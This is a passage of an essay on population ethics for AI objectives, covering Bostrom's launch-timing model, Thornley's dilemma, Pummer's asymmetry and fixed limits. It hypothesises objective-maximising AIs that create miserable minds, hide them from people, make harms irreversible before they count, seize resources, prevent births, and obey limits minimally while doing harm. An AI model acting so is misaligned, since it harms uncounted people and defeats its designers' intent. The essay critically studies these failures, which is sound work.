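The 97% figure depends on counting a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to a year now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 40 years are then worth 18.2 years of life today and the 1,400 years are worth 32.6, so the break-even risk falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%.

People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom models this by raising the value of a life to the power 0.74, an exponent based on research in health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Without discounting, this lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%.

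*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tests seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. The table below gives its results for cases where waiting does not make the launch safer, and the exact break-even risks that its formulas imply.

| Assumptions | Highest tested risk at which to launch | Lowest tested risk at which never to launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 95% | 99% | 97% |
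| 3% discount rate | 20% | 50% | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 50% | 80% | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing value | 50% | 80% | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference, but it would be a crude way to make an AI cautious. The AI would give a person one more year of life today even if that took away 19 years of the same person's life a century from now.

Diminishing value has a different weakness, which is that this formula still puts no upper limit on the value of a life. Suppose an AI could take a gamble that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of giving everyone a billion years of life and would otherwise kill them all. The gamble would score about 457, compared with 15 for an ordinary 40 years, so the AI would take it. With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, even an endless life is worth only 33.3, so the AI would refuse. Ratings between 0 and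 1, as in Hibbard's design, also limit the danger. If people rated their ordinary future at 0.6 and early death at 0, no benefit could justify a risk of death above 40%.

The answer to the same question determines how many resources the AI would seek. In 2003 Bostrom noted that extra wealth adds little to a rich person's well-being, but that advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers without any obvious limit. If there is no limit, an AI that counted only 8.3 billion people might still try to acquire as much of the universe as it could. It would save resources for those people to use later, but would have no reason to leave any for after the last of them died.

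### How long to wait

If safety research reduces the risk over time, the AI must also decide when to act. In Bostrom's model, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, while the risk of a failed launch shrinks at a continuous rate r. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The best launch date is then 9.4 years away, when the risk is about 19%. By then, about 21% of the people alive today will have died. Another year of research would reduce the risk by nearly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of those still alive would die during that year, and the two effects roughly cancel.

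A 3% discount rate lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If later life is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding diminishing value raises it to 8.4 years, with a risk of 20.6% at launch. None of these changes makes the AI wait nearly as long as a total utilitarian would. If the risk were 10%, reducing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of about five and a half months in the undiscounted model, compared with more than 10 million years in the 2003 calculation.

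Research may progress fastest once a superintelligent system exists and people can test it. Bostrom therefore suggests reaching that stage quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already reduced death rates to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Safe life extension could make an AI wait longer, because fewer of the people it counted would die in the meantime.

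### Old people and later generations

Giving priority to people who are worse off generally strengthens the case for launching sooner, although Bostrom argues this without giving figures. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. If one person can expect to live 5 more years and a second person 60, and each faces a constant yearly risk of death, the first has a 14% chance of surviving a ten-year delay and the second has an 85% chance.

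The conclusion changes if a life of about 70 years is already full and further years add little. Early launch would then endanger the young for little benefit, and the old would have little at stake. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their last year they would trade for perfect health, over two in three refused to part with more than a month.

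The choice between a fixed list and a presentist rule also affects how much risk an AI would take. People on a fixed list grow older together. Once they had only 10 years left on average, the break-even risk would be 99.3% without discounting. With a 3% discount rate, it would rise from the original 44% to 76%. By the end of the century, an AI with a list made in 2026 might risk everyone's life to save the oldest fifth of the population.

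Under a presentist rule, the average age of the people counted rises much less, but the AI might take a similar gamble for every generation. One critic of Bostrom's paper points out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for slim chances of immortality. Suppose each generation can try something with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a 90% chance of having no effect. Trying it raises life expectancy from 40 years to 106, so the AI would try it in each generation until it worked or humanity died out, which are equally likely.

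### What existing people want

Several critics object that the calculation ignores future people and also misrepresents what existing people want. People want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and many want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but expects its effects to roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

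In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that this considers only people now alive and leaves out later generations, whom he also cares about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which the paper doesn't discuss.

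Bostrom treats the person-affecting stance as one possible part of a fuller moral view, worth studying separately before combining it with the others, and does not claim that it is correct. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this part of the analysis first. Studying one part separately is a reasonable defence for a philosopher comparing theories, but not for a designer who gave an AI that part as its whole objective.

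One commenter doubts that people care strongly about the future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. But even modest concern could change the result considerably. Another commenter adjusted Bostrom's undiscounted model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%. Giving up a tenth of it, or about 77 years each, would let them wait about 22 years, until the risk had fallen to 16%. An AI that followed living people's wishes could take this willingness into account, while one that counted only the years they lived would launch at 32%.

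## What the rules permit toward people who are not counted

An AI that gives some people's welfare no weight may do worse than neglect them. Under its objective, it should create a person who will be miserable if doing so brings any benefit to someone whose welfare does count.

Pummer imagines a button that would bring Zeke into existence with 60 years of suffering and no happiness, without affecting anyone else. Pressing it is clearly wrong, but if Zeke's welfare has no weight, pressing it scores the same as not pressing it. Even a trivial benefit to someone who counts would then favor pressing it. Suppose Zeke would be a conscious program whose work saves Ana a few minutes a year. A contented program, Yara, could do the same work but would use slightly more electricity, so the objective would favor creating Zeke.

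| Option | Ana | New worker | Score counting Ana alone | Score counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | 80 | – | 80 | 80 |
| Create Yara | 80.005 | 300 | 80.005 | 380.005 |
| Create Zeke | 80.01 | −600 | 80.01 | −519.99 |

An AI that counts only Ana creates Zeke. It gains nothing from his misery itself, but preventing it would use a little electricity. The AI would also create a million people like Zeke if each one benefited Ana.

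The same indifference affects how the AI responds to other people's actions. In Thornley's example, Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. Her act seems right, but it is wrong if the extra people's welfare doesn't matter at all. An AI with this objective would let someone else create the miserable people if intervening would make Ana even slightly worse off.

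How long Zeke goes uncounted depends on the rule. A presentist AI counts him once he exists, and at its next decision it will help him if he gains more than Ana loses. If it foresees this, it has a reason to make his condition irreversible beforehand. It could also create minds that live and die between two decisions, so that they are never counted. A necessitarian AI that recalculates whom it counts at each decision has the same incentives, while one with a fixed list never counts Zeke. If the AI takes its goal from people's wishes, as in Yudkowsky's and Kosoy's proposals, Zeke matters as much as those people want him to.

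*My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (Thornley, posting as EJT, 2024) traces this indifference to two premises behind many person-affecting views. The first is that one outcome can't be worse than another without being worse for someone. The second is that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. Together they imply that creating Zeke is not worse than not creating Zeke if it makes no one else worse off. A defender can amend the second premise so that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, but not better. Creating Zeke can then count as worse, but the defender has to explain why existence can be worse for someone but not better.

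David Boonin accepts that it can be permissible to create the worse-off of two possible people. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg (2022) finds a problem with this position and traces it to the person-affecting view the position implies.

People with good lives can lose a great deal too. The philosopher Tomi Francis compares three outcomes for a hundred existing people and ten billion possible ones:

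| Outcome | One hundred existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 each | – |
| B | 41 each | 41 each |
| C | 40 each | 100 each |

A necessitarian AI chooses B. Compared with C, B gives the hundred people one more point each, or 100 points in all, and gives the ten billion 590 billion fewer points in total. Francis uses the case to argue that creating happy people is good. B is better than A because it is better for the hundred and the newcomers have happy lives. C is better than B because a few people lose slightly and billions gain enormously. So C is better than A, and the only difference between them is that C adds ten billion happy people. The necessitarian AI avoids this conclusion by denying that C is better than B, which is probably the hardest step to deny.

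### Depleted resources and broken glass

Suppose an AI that manages a region's groundwater faces Parfit's choice between conserving resources and depleting them. Pumping out all the water would give the 50 million people now alive a welfare of 81 each instead of 80. Over the following centuries, 500 million people would have a welfare of 30 each instead of 80.

If an AI's objective counts only the people now alive, it should pump the water, because pumping gains them 50 million points. The later loss is 25 billion points, but it is not a loss to anyone in particular, because different people would have lived if the AI had conserved the water. Parfit describes three views of whether this fact matters morally. It might remove the objection to depletion, weaken it, or make no difference. Every restriction on whose welfare counts builds the first view, that the objection is removed, into the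 AI.

Broken glass left in a wood is a simpler case, because the child it cuts a hundred years later would have existed anyway and walked through unharmed. Parfit compares leaving the glass to shooting an arrow into a distant wood where it might hit somebody. Not knowing who is there is no excuse, and neither is distance in space or time. He rejects even the economists' practice of discounting later harms. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury ten years from now still has 61% of the weight of an injury today, whereas presentism gives it no weight if the victim is not yet born.

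*Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* shows how strange this is. A hiker drops a bottle, returns ten years later and sees a child cut herself on the pieces. On learning that she is eight, the hiker is relieved, believing that dropping the bottle was not wrong because she had not yet been born. If the victim were equally likely to be any age from four to thirteen, then at the time the bottle fell, a presentist AI would have given the danger only 40% of its proper weight, because children at six of those ten ages would not yet have been born.

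The post also describes sea walls for Bangladesh that take 20 years to build and then save thousands of lives in a typhoon. Under presentism, the engineers should have counted only the people who would be over 20 when it struck. One commenter gives the necessitarian answer that the engineers should count everyone the walls will save who would have been born anyway, but not the additional children those survivors will have. This advice is sensible for engineers because they have little control over who is born in Bangladesh. A powerful AI would have far more control over who is born, so under the same rule it would ignore nearly all the young people the walls would save.

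### Thornley's dilemma

A defender of person-affecting views can give up the claim that creating happy people makes the world no better, and claim only that nobody is required to create them. Thornley's main argument is against this weaker claim. It starts with the choice between creating Unhealthy and creating Healthy, here renamed Amy (welfare 1) and Bobby (welfare 100). Narrow views permit creating either, while wide views require creating Bobby.

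For narrow views, Thornley adds a third option and calls the result Expanded Non-Identity.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | – | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

Narrow views permitted options 1 and 2 when there were no others. Now they must accept at least one of three verdicts:

- *Option 1 is still permissible.* Option 3 is better for Amy, the only person in option 1. It adds only a person with a good life, and it is perfectly equal. It is hard to see how choosing option 1 could be acceptable.
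- *Option 3 is permissible.* Compared with option 2, this gives Amy a mediocre life and cuts Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10. The verdict looks worse the better Bobby's life could have been.
- *Only option 2 is permissible.* Adding option 3 has then made option 1 wrong, although option 3 is itself wrong.

Thornley compares the last verdict to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. The waiter came back to say there was also cherry, and Morgenbesser replied that in that case he would have the blueberry.

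The first two verdicts apply to a necessitarian AI. Neither Amy nor Bobby exists under every option, so all three options score zero. A presentist AI and one with a fixed list also score the options equally. This is worse for an AI than for a human moralist. A person who is permitted to choose option 1 can still reject it out of kindness, but an AI that maximises the welfare of counted people must choose it if it gives Ana a hundredth of a point more than the others do.

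An AI that compares options in pairs accepts the third verdict. Amy exists under options 1 and 3 and does better under 3. Bobby exists under options 2 and 3 and does better under 2. Nobody exists under both 1 and 2, so neither is better than the other, and option 2 is the only one that no other option beats. Most people would want this result, but the AI reaches it only because option 3 is available. Whoever controls the list of options could therefore change whom the AI creates by adding or removing an option it would never choose.

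Wide views lead to option 2 without these difficulties, but Thornley objects to them using a case with successive choices. Two levers control who will exist. Pulling the left lever creates Amy with welfare 1, and pulling the right lever prevents the creation of Bobby, who would have welfare 100. Any person-affecting view permits either pulling or not pulling each lever when it is considered separately, since nobody is required to create a happy person. But someone who pulls both levers creates Amy and not Bobby, which wide views forbid in a single choice.

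A wide view might permit pulling the levers one after the other. But if someone ties the levers together, so that the only options are to pull both or neither, the choice is between Amy and Bobby, and pulling both is wrong. The effects on Amy and Bobby are the same in both cases, so it seems odd that tying the levers together should change whether pulling both is permitted.

A wide view might instead always forbid declining to have one child and later having another whose life would be worse. A friend who asks whether to have a child must then first describe every earlier decision about children. If the friend once declined to have a child whose life would have been even better, having this one is wrong, however wonderful the child's life would be.

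Thornley also considers views that depend on what the person foresaw or intended, and proves that no wide view can avoid the problem. The proof assumes that neither the string nor past choices matter. Pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied, so it is also wrong when they are untied. It is therefore wrong to pull the right lever once the left one is down. If past choices don't matter, it is also wrong to pull the right lever when the left one is still up. But that only means declining to create Bobby, which every person-affecting view permits, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

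An AI that counts people by role, such as "the next child", has this problem if it counts only roles that someone fills under every option. With the levers untied, the AI can create nobody, so no role is filled under every option and all the options score the same. With the levers tied, either Amy or Bobby will be the next child, and the AI chooses Bobby. An engineer could therefore change who is born by tying the levers together.

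One possible reply is that a planner should judge whole sequences of choices in advance. Creating Amy alone is wrong while the AI can still create Bobby alone. Once Amy exists, that option is gone, and the AI may decline to create Bobby. This reply suits an AI that makes plans and keeps to them, but it means that two AIs facing the same decision about Bobby would have different duties if one had planned badly earlier. That is awkward, but it seems less dangerous than a narrow rule under which Ana's hundredth of a point determines the choice.

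An AI that takes its goal from people's idealised wishes has no rule of its own about Amy and Bobby, so the dilemma does not affect it directly. The people it consults would have to face the dilemma instead.

### Relying on counted people's wishes

The first reply to the moral objection is that the wishes of living people protect those who are not counted. Living people care about their children and grandchildren, and many would be appalled at the thought of Zeke, so if the AI follows their wishes, it will not create him.

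This protection depends on how much living people care about those who are not counted, and they probably care less about people in the distant future. It is also weaker if the AI promotes living people's welfare but ignores what they want for others. Such an AI would count their distress about Zeke, but it could prevent that distress by keeping him secret. Yudkowsky's procedure is better in this respect because it is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

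Hubinger fears a tyranny of the present, in which the people who are counted might not care about those who are not, even after idealisation. Arbital discusses this possibility under the name "selfish bastards". Suppose that 90% of people, even after idealisation, would happily live in a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. Even in Bostrom's parliamentary model, their enjoyment would outweigh the objections of the other 10%, who include the people building the AI.

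The usual arguments for counting everyone equally fail here. Being fair to the 90% would mean being less fair to the artificial people. The 90% did not support the project, so its builders would not betray an ally by overruling them. The builders also cannot defer to the majority as wiser than themselves, because by their own standards it is not.

Hibbard's fixed list would not stop the majority from enslaving the minority either. Suppose everyone on the list rates a future without slavery at 0.8. In a future with slavery, the 90% majority would rate it 1 and the 10% minority would rate it 0. The average rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the agent chooses slavery. Hibbard's curve gives more weight to dissatisfied people, but slavery still scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.88. The limits on ratings also stop the minority from expressing how strongly it objects.

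Arbital's article proposes a veto for the people who contributed to the AI:

1. The AI works out the shared idealised wishes of everyone alive.
2. It works out the shared idealised wishes of the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. These decide whether to accept or reject the first result, but cannot amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first step without those parts of people's idealised decision-making that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
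4. The contributors' wishes decide whether to accept the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

At each stage, the AI removes tactical considerations. The 90% cannot soften their wishes just to get past the veto, and the contributors can reject a future only if they judge it too horrible to allow, not because they would prefer the fallback. The article describes the third step as poetic justice because, if acting without regard for others is acceptable, people who would do so cannot complain when the contributors exclude that part of them.

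The veto gives Zeke a second protection, but only if the contributors care more about artificial people than most people do. The article assumes that they do. If they resembled everyone else, 90% of them would also favour slavery. And because they can only accept or reject the whole future, they might accept one that was excellent for billions of people and miserable for a few thousand.

The third step depends on who counts as "everyone else". Suppose 60 of the 90 people in every hundred who favour slavery would respect other humans even with unchecked power, but would not respect artificial people. If the test covers only how they treat people who already exist, those 60 pass and form a majority of the 70 who remain. To exclude them, the designer has to specify that artificial people count as others, which already decides part of the question that the procedure was supposed to leave to people's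 wishes.

A veto could also block moral progress. In the article's example, ancient Greeks design such an AI, look at the future it proposes and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Consulting the contributors' idealised wishes, rather than letting them inspect the result themselves, should reduce this risk.

### Counting misery but not happiness

The second reply changes the objective so that the AI counts the misery of contingent people but not their happiness. The AI would then have a reason not to create Zeke, but no reason to create crowds of happy people. Pummer calls this pair of judgements the Procreation Asymmetry, and many people find both convincing.

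For an AI that adds up scores, though, every birth then looks like a risk with no possible benefit. Suppose one new life in a thousand is miserable, with a welfare of −50, and the rest are happy. The AI scores each birth at

0.001 × (−50) + 0.999 × 0 = −0.05

The happy lives contribute nothing, however good they are. With 120 million births a year, the AI's expected score falls by 6 million points annually. Suppose the AI could prevent all further births, and doing so lowered the lifetime welfare of each of the 8.3 billion people now alive by 5 points. It would lose 41.5 billion points, so preventing births would score higher if humanity would otherwise last more than about 7,000 years.

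The AI might first try to make misery rarer. If it reduced the rate to one life in a million, the break-even point would rise to about 7 million years. But only ending births would reduce the expected misery to zero. The same arithmetic leads to the earlier result, in which an asymmetric rule could justify killing everyone now alive.

Counting the bad parts of good lives makes the problem worse. Pummer gives the example of another Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her life is well worth living, but she could still object to being created because of the suffering. If a year of suffering subtracts one point, every life like hers scores −0.5, and the break-even point falls to about 700 years.

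Pummer accepts that Amy's suffering is a reason against creating her, but denies that creating her is wrong. The argument distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can only make an act acceptable despite requiring reasons against it. A person's suffering gives a requiring reason not to create them, while their happiness gives a permitting reason to create them. An act is wrong if the requiring reasons favour some alternative and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to excuse it. Amy's 60 happy years are enough to excuse her six bad months, so creating her is permissible but not required.

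Pummer treats risk in the same way. If Amy had a 99% chance of 60 happy years and a 1% chance of a life containing only six months of suffering, the small risk would be a weak requiring reason against creating her, and the large chance of happiness would be enough to justify creating her anyway.

The view also deals with many versions of the non-identity problem. Suppose we could instead create Bobby, who would have the same 60 years of happiness as Amy but no suffering. Creating Amy is then wrong, because her life would contain more suffering than Bobby's and no extra happiness to make up for it. If Amy would have 40 happy years and Bobby 60, and neither would suffer at all, Pummer accepts that creating either is permissible. If each would also suffer for six months, creating Amy is wrong, because Bobby's extra happiness partly cancels, or "silences", the reason against creating him. All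 real lives contain some suffering, so an AI that followed this view would usually have a reason to conserve resources for whoever came later.

To use the view, a designer would have to replace a single score with two stages. The AI would first discard every wrong option, then choose the remaining option that was best for the counted people. It would no longer have a reason to end births, but the first stage could still allow it to create miserable people. Pummer thinks that the happiness of some people can help to excuse the misery of others, and suspects that one could permissibly create the miserable Zeke as a side effect of creating billions of very happy people. An AI could exploit this to get Zeke's labour for Ana by finding a plan that also created billions of happy minds.

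The designer might close the gap by letting only a person's own happiness justify that person's suffering. But then it would be wrong to create billions of very happy people if one of them was sure to be even slightly miserable, which Pummer finds implausibly extreme. If one life in a thousand is miserable, 120 million births a year include about 120,000 miserable people, so under this rule it would be wrong for any generation to have children.

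Judging each possible child by that child's own prospects would avoid this, as long as nobody could predict which children would be miserable. If a capable AI could make that prediction, the rule would require the AI to prevent those births. Many people would welcome that in the worst cases, but it would again give the AI a reason to control who is born.

Pummer leaves open how to weigh benefits to existing people against these reasons, so the view does not settle how large a benefit to Ana could justify a given risk to Zeke. The view also needs an extra rule for cases like that of Kai, Lena and Milo, where every option loses to another and the first stage might leave the AI with no permitted option.

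### Fixed limits on creating people

The third reply leaves contingent people out of the objective and protects them with limits the AI may not break. Lukas Gloor defends a similar division in a comment on Thornley's post. Gloor thinks person-affecting views need not include an account of what would be best for possible people. In his view, someone can care mainly about existing people and still follow a minimal rule, "don't be a jerk", towards anyone whose existence depends on their choices.

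Gloor takes this rule's content from ordinary thinking about parents. People may choose not to have children, and they may have eight or more if they can cope. But they must not have a child and then abandon it, or choose to have an unhappy child when they could have had a happier one by giving up almost nothing. Parents may also give money to charity instead of spending it all on their children, as long as the children are all right.

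This gives a plausible answer to the choice between Amy and Bobby, because creating Amy at 1 when Bobby could easily have had 100 is careless. But people apply such rules with judgement, and rarely look for the least they can do to comply. An AI that maximises counted people's welfare within fixed limits would look for that minimum.

| Possible limit | What the designer must decide | How an AI could obey it and still do harm |
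|---|---|---|
| Create nobody whose life is likely to be bad | How likely, and how bad | Create servants whose lives are barely good enough |
| Keep everyone it creates above a minimum level of welfare | How to measure welfare, and over what period | Make beings that score well on the measure but suffer in ways it misses |
| Create no conscious minds | Which machines are conscious | Persuade people to create them instead |
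| Leave no hazard that could injure anyone, born or unborn | Which risks are too small to matter | Cause harm that is not an injury, such as poverty |
| Leave later generations as much per person as people have now | Which resources can replace others | Reduce the number of people born |

The minimum level is hard to set. If it is zero, the AI can create ten trillion servants at a welfare of 1, as in the earlier comparison with replacement. It has no reason to give them more, because each additional point would take something from the counted people. Pummer discusses a higher standard, under which there is a reason not to create anyone who would have less than 50 years of happiness. He doubts it because of a case in which opening a fridge to get watermelon also creates a person in a remote, uninhabited place, who enjoys one pleasant day and dies peacefully at sunset. A strict version of the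 standard would make it wrong to open the fridge, although nobody suffers. But for an AI that can manufacture minds, a standard that is too high may be the safer mistake, since it only prevents some harmless lives.

A limit on the probability of a miserable life raises the same difficulty. If the limit is zero, the AI cannot create anyone, because any new person has some chance of a miserable life. If the limit is 1%, the AI has no reason to reduce the chance further, and a billion new minds could include 10 million miserable ones.

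The designer must also decide whether the AI has to prevent others from creating miserable people or only avoid creating them itself. If the limit covers only the AI's own acts, the AI can stand by while a company creates a million miserable people like Zeke, or even encourage the company to do it. If the AI must prevent anyone from creating such people, it has a reason to supervise every laboratory and perhaps every family. Pummer intends his view to cover allowing these people to be created as well as creating them, but notes that one can combine it with the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A designer could forbid the AI to create such people or help others do so, and leave prevention to human governments.

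Some of these limits are probably worth having even though none is complete. A ban on creating conscious minds would prevent the worst cases, in which the AI makes enormous numbers of miserable beings, and it would not require the AI to measure how well their lives went. The ban could also cover machines that might be conscious, though this would rule out some useful ones. A rule against leaving hazards would cover the broken glass without identifying the victim, just as building regulations protect whoever lives in a house.

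Depletion is harder to forbid in this way. Using up the groundwater injures nobody, and the people who later live without it would not have existed if the AI had chosen otherwise. To write the limit, the designer would have to specify how much water the AI must leave, for how many people and for how long. Setting that amount would mean weighing later people's welfare against the needs of people now alive, even though the objective leaves later people out.
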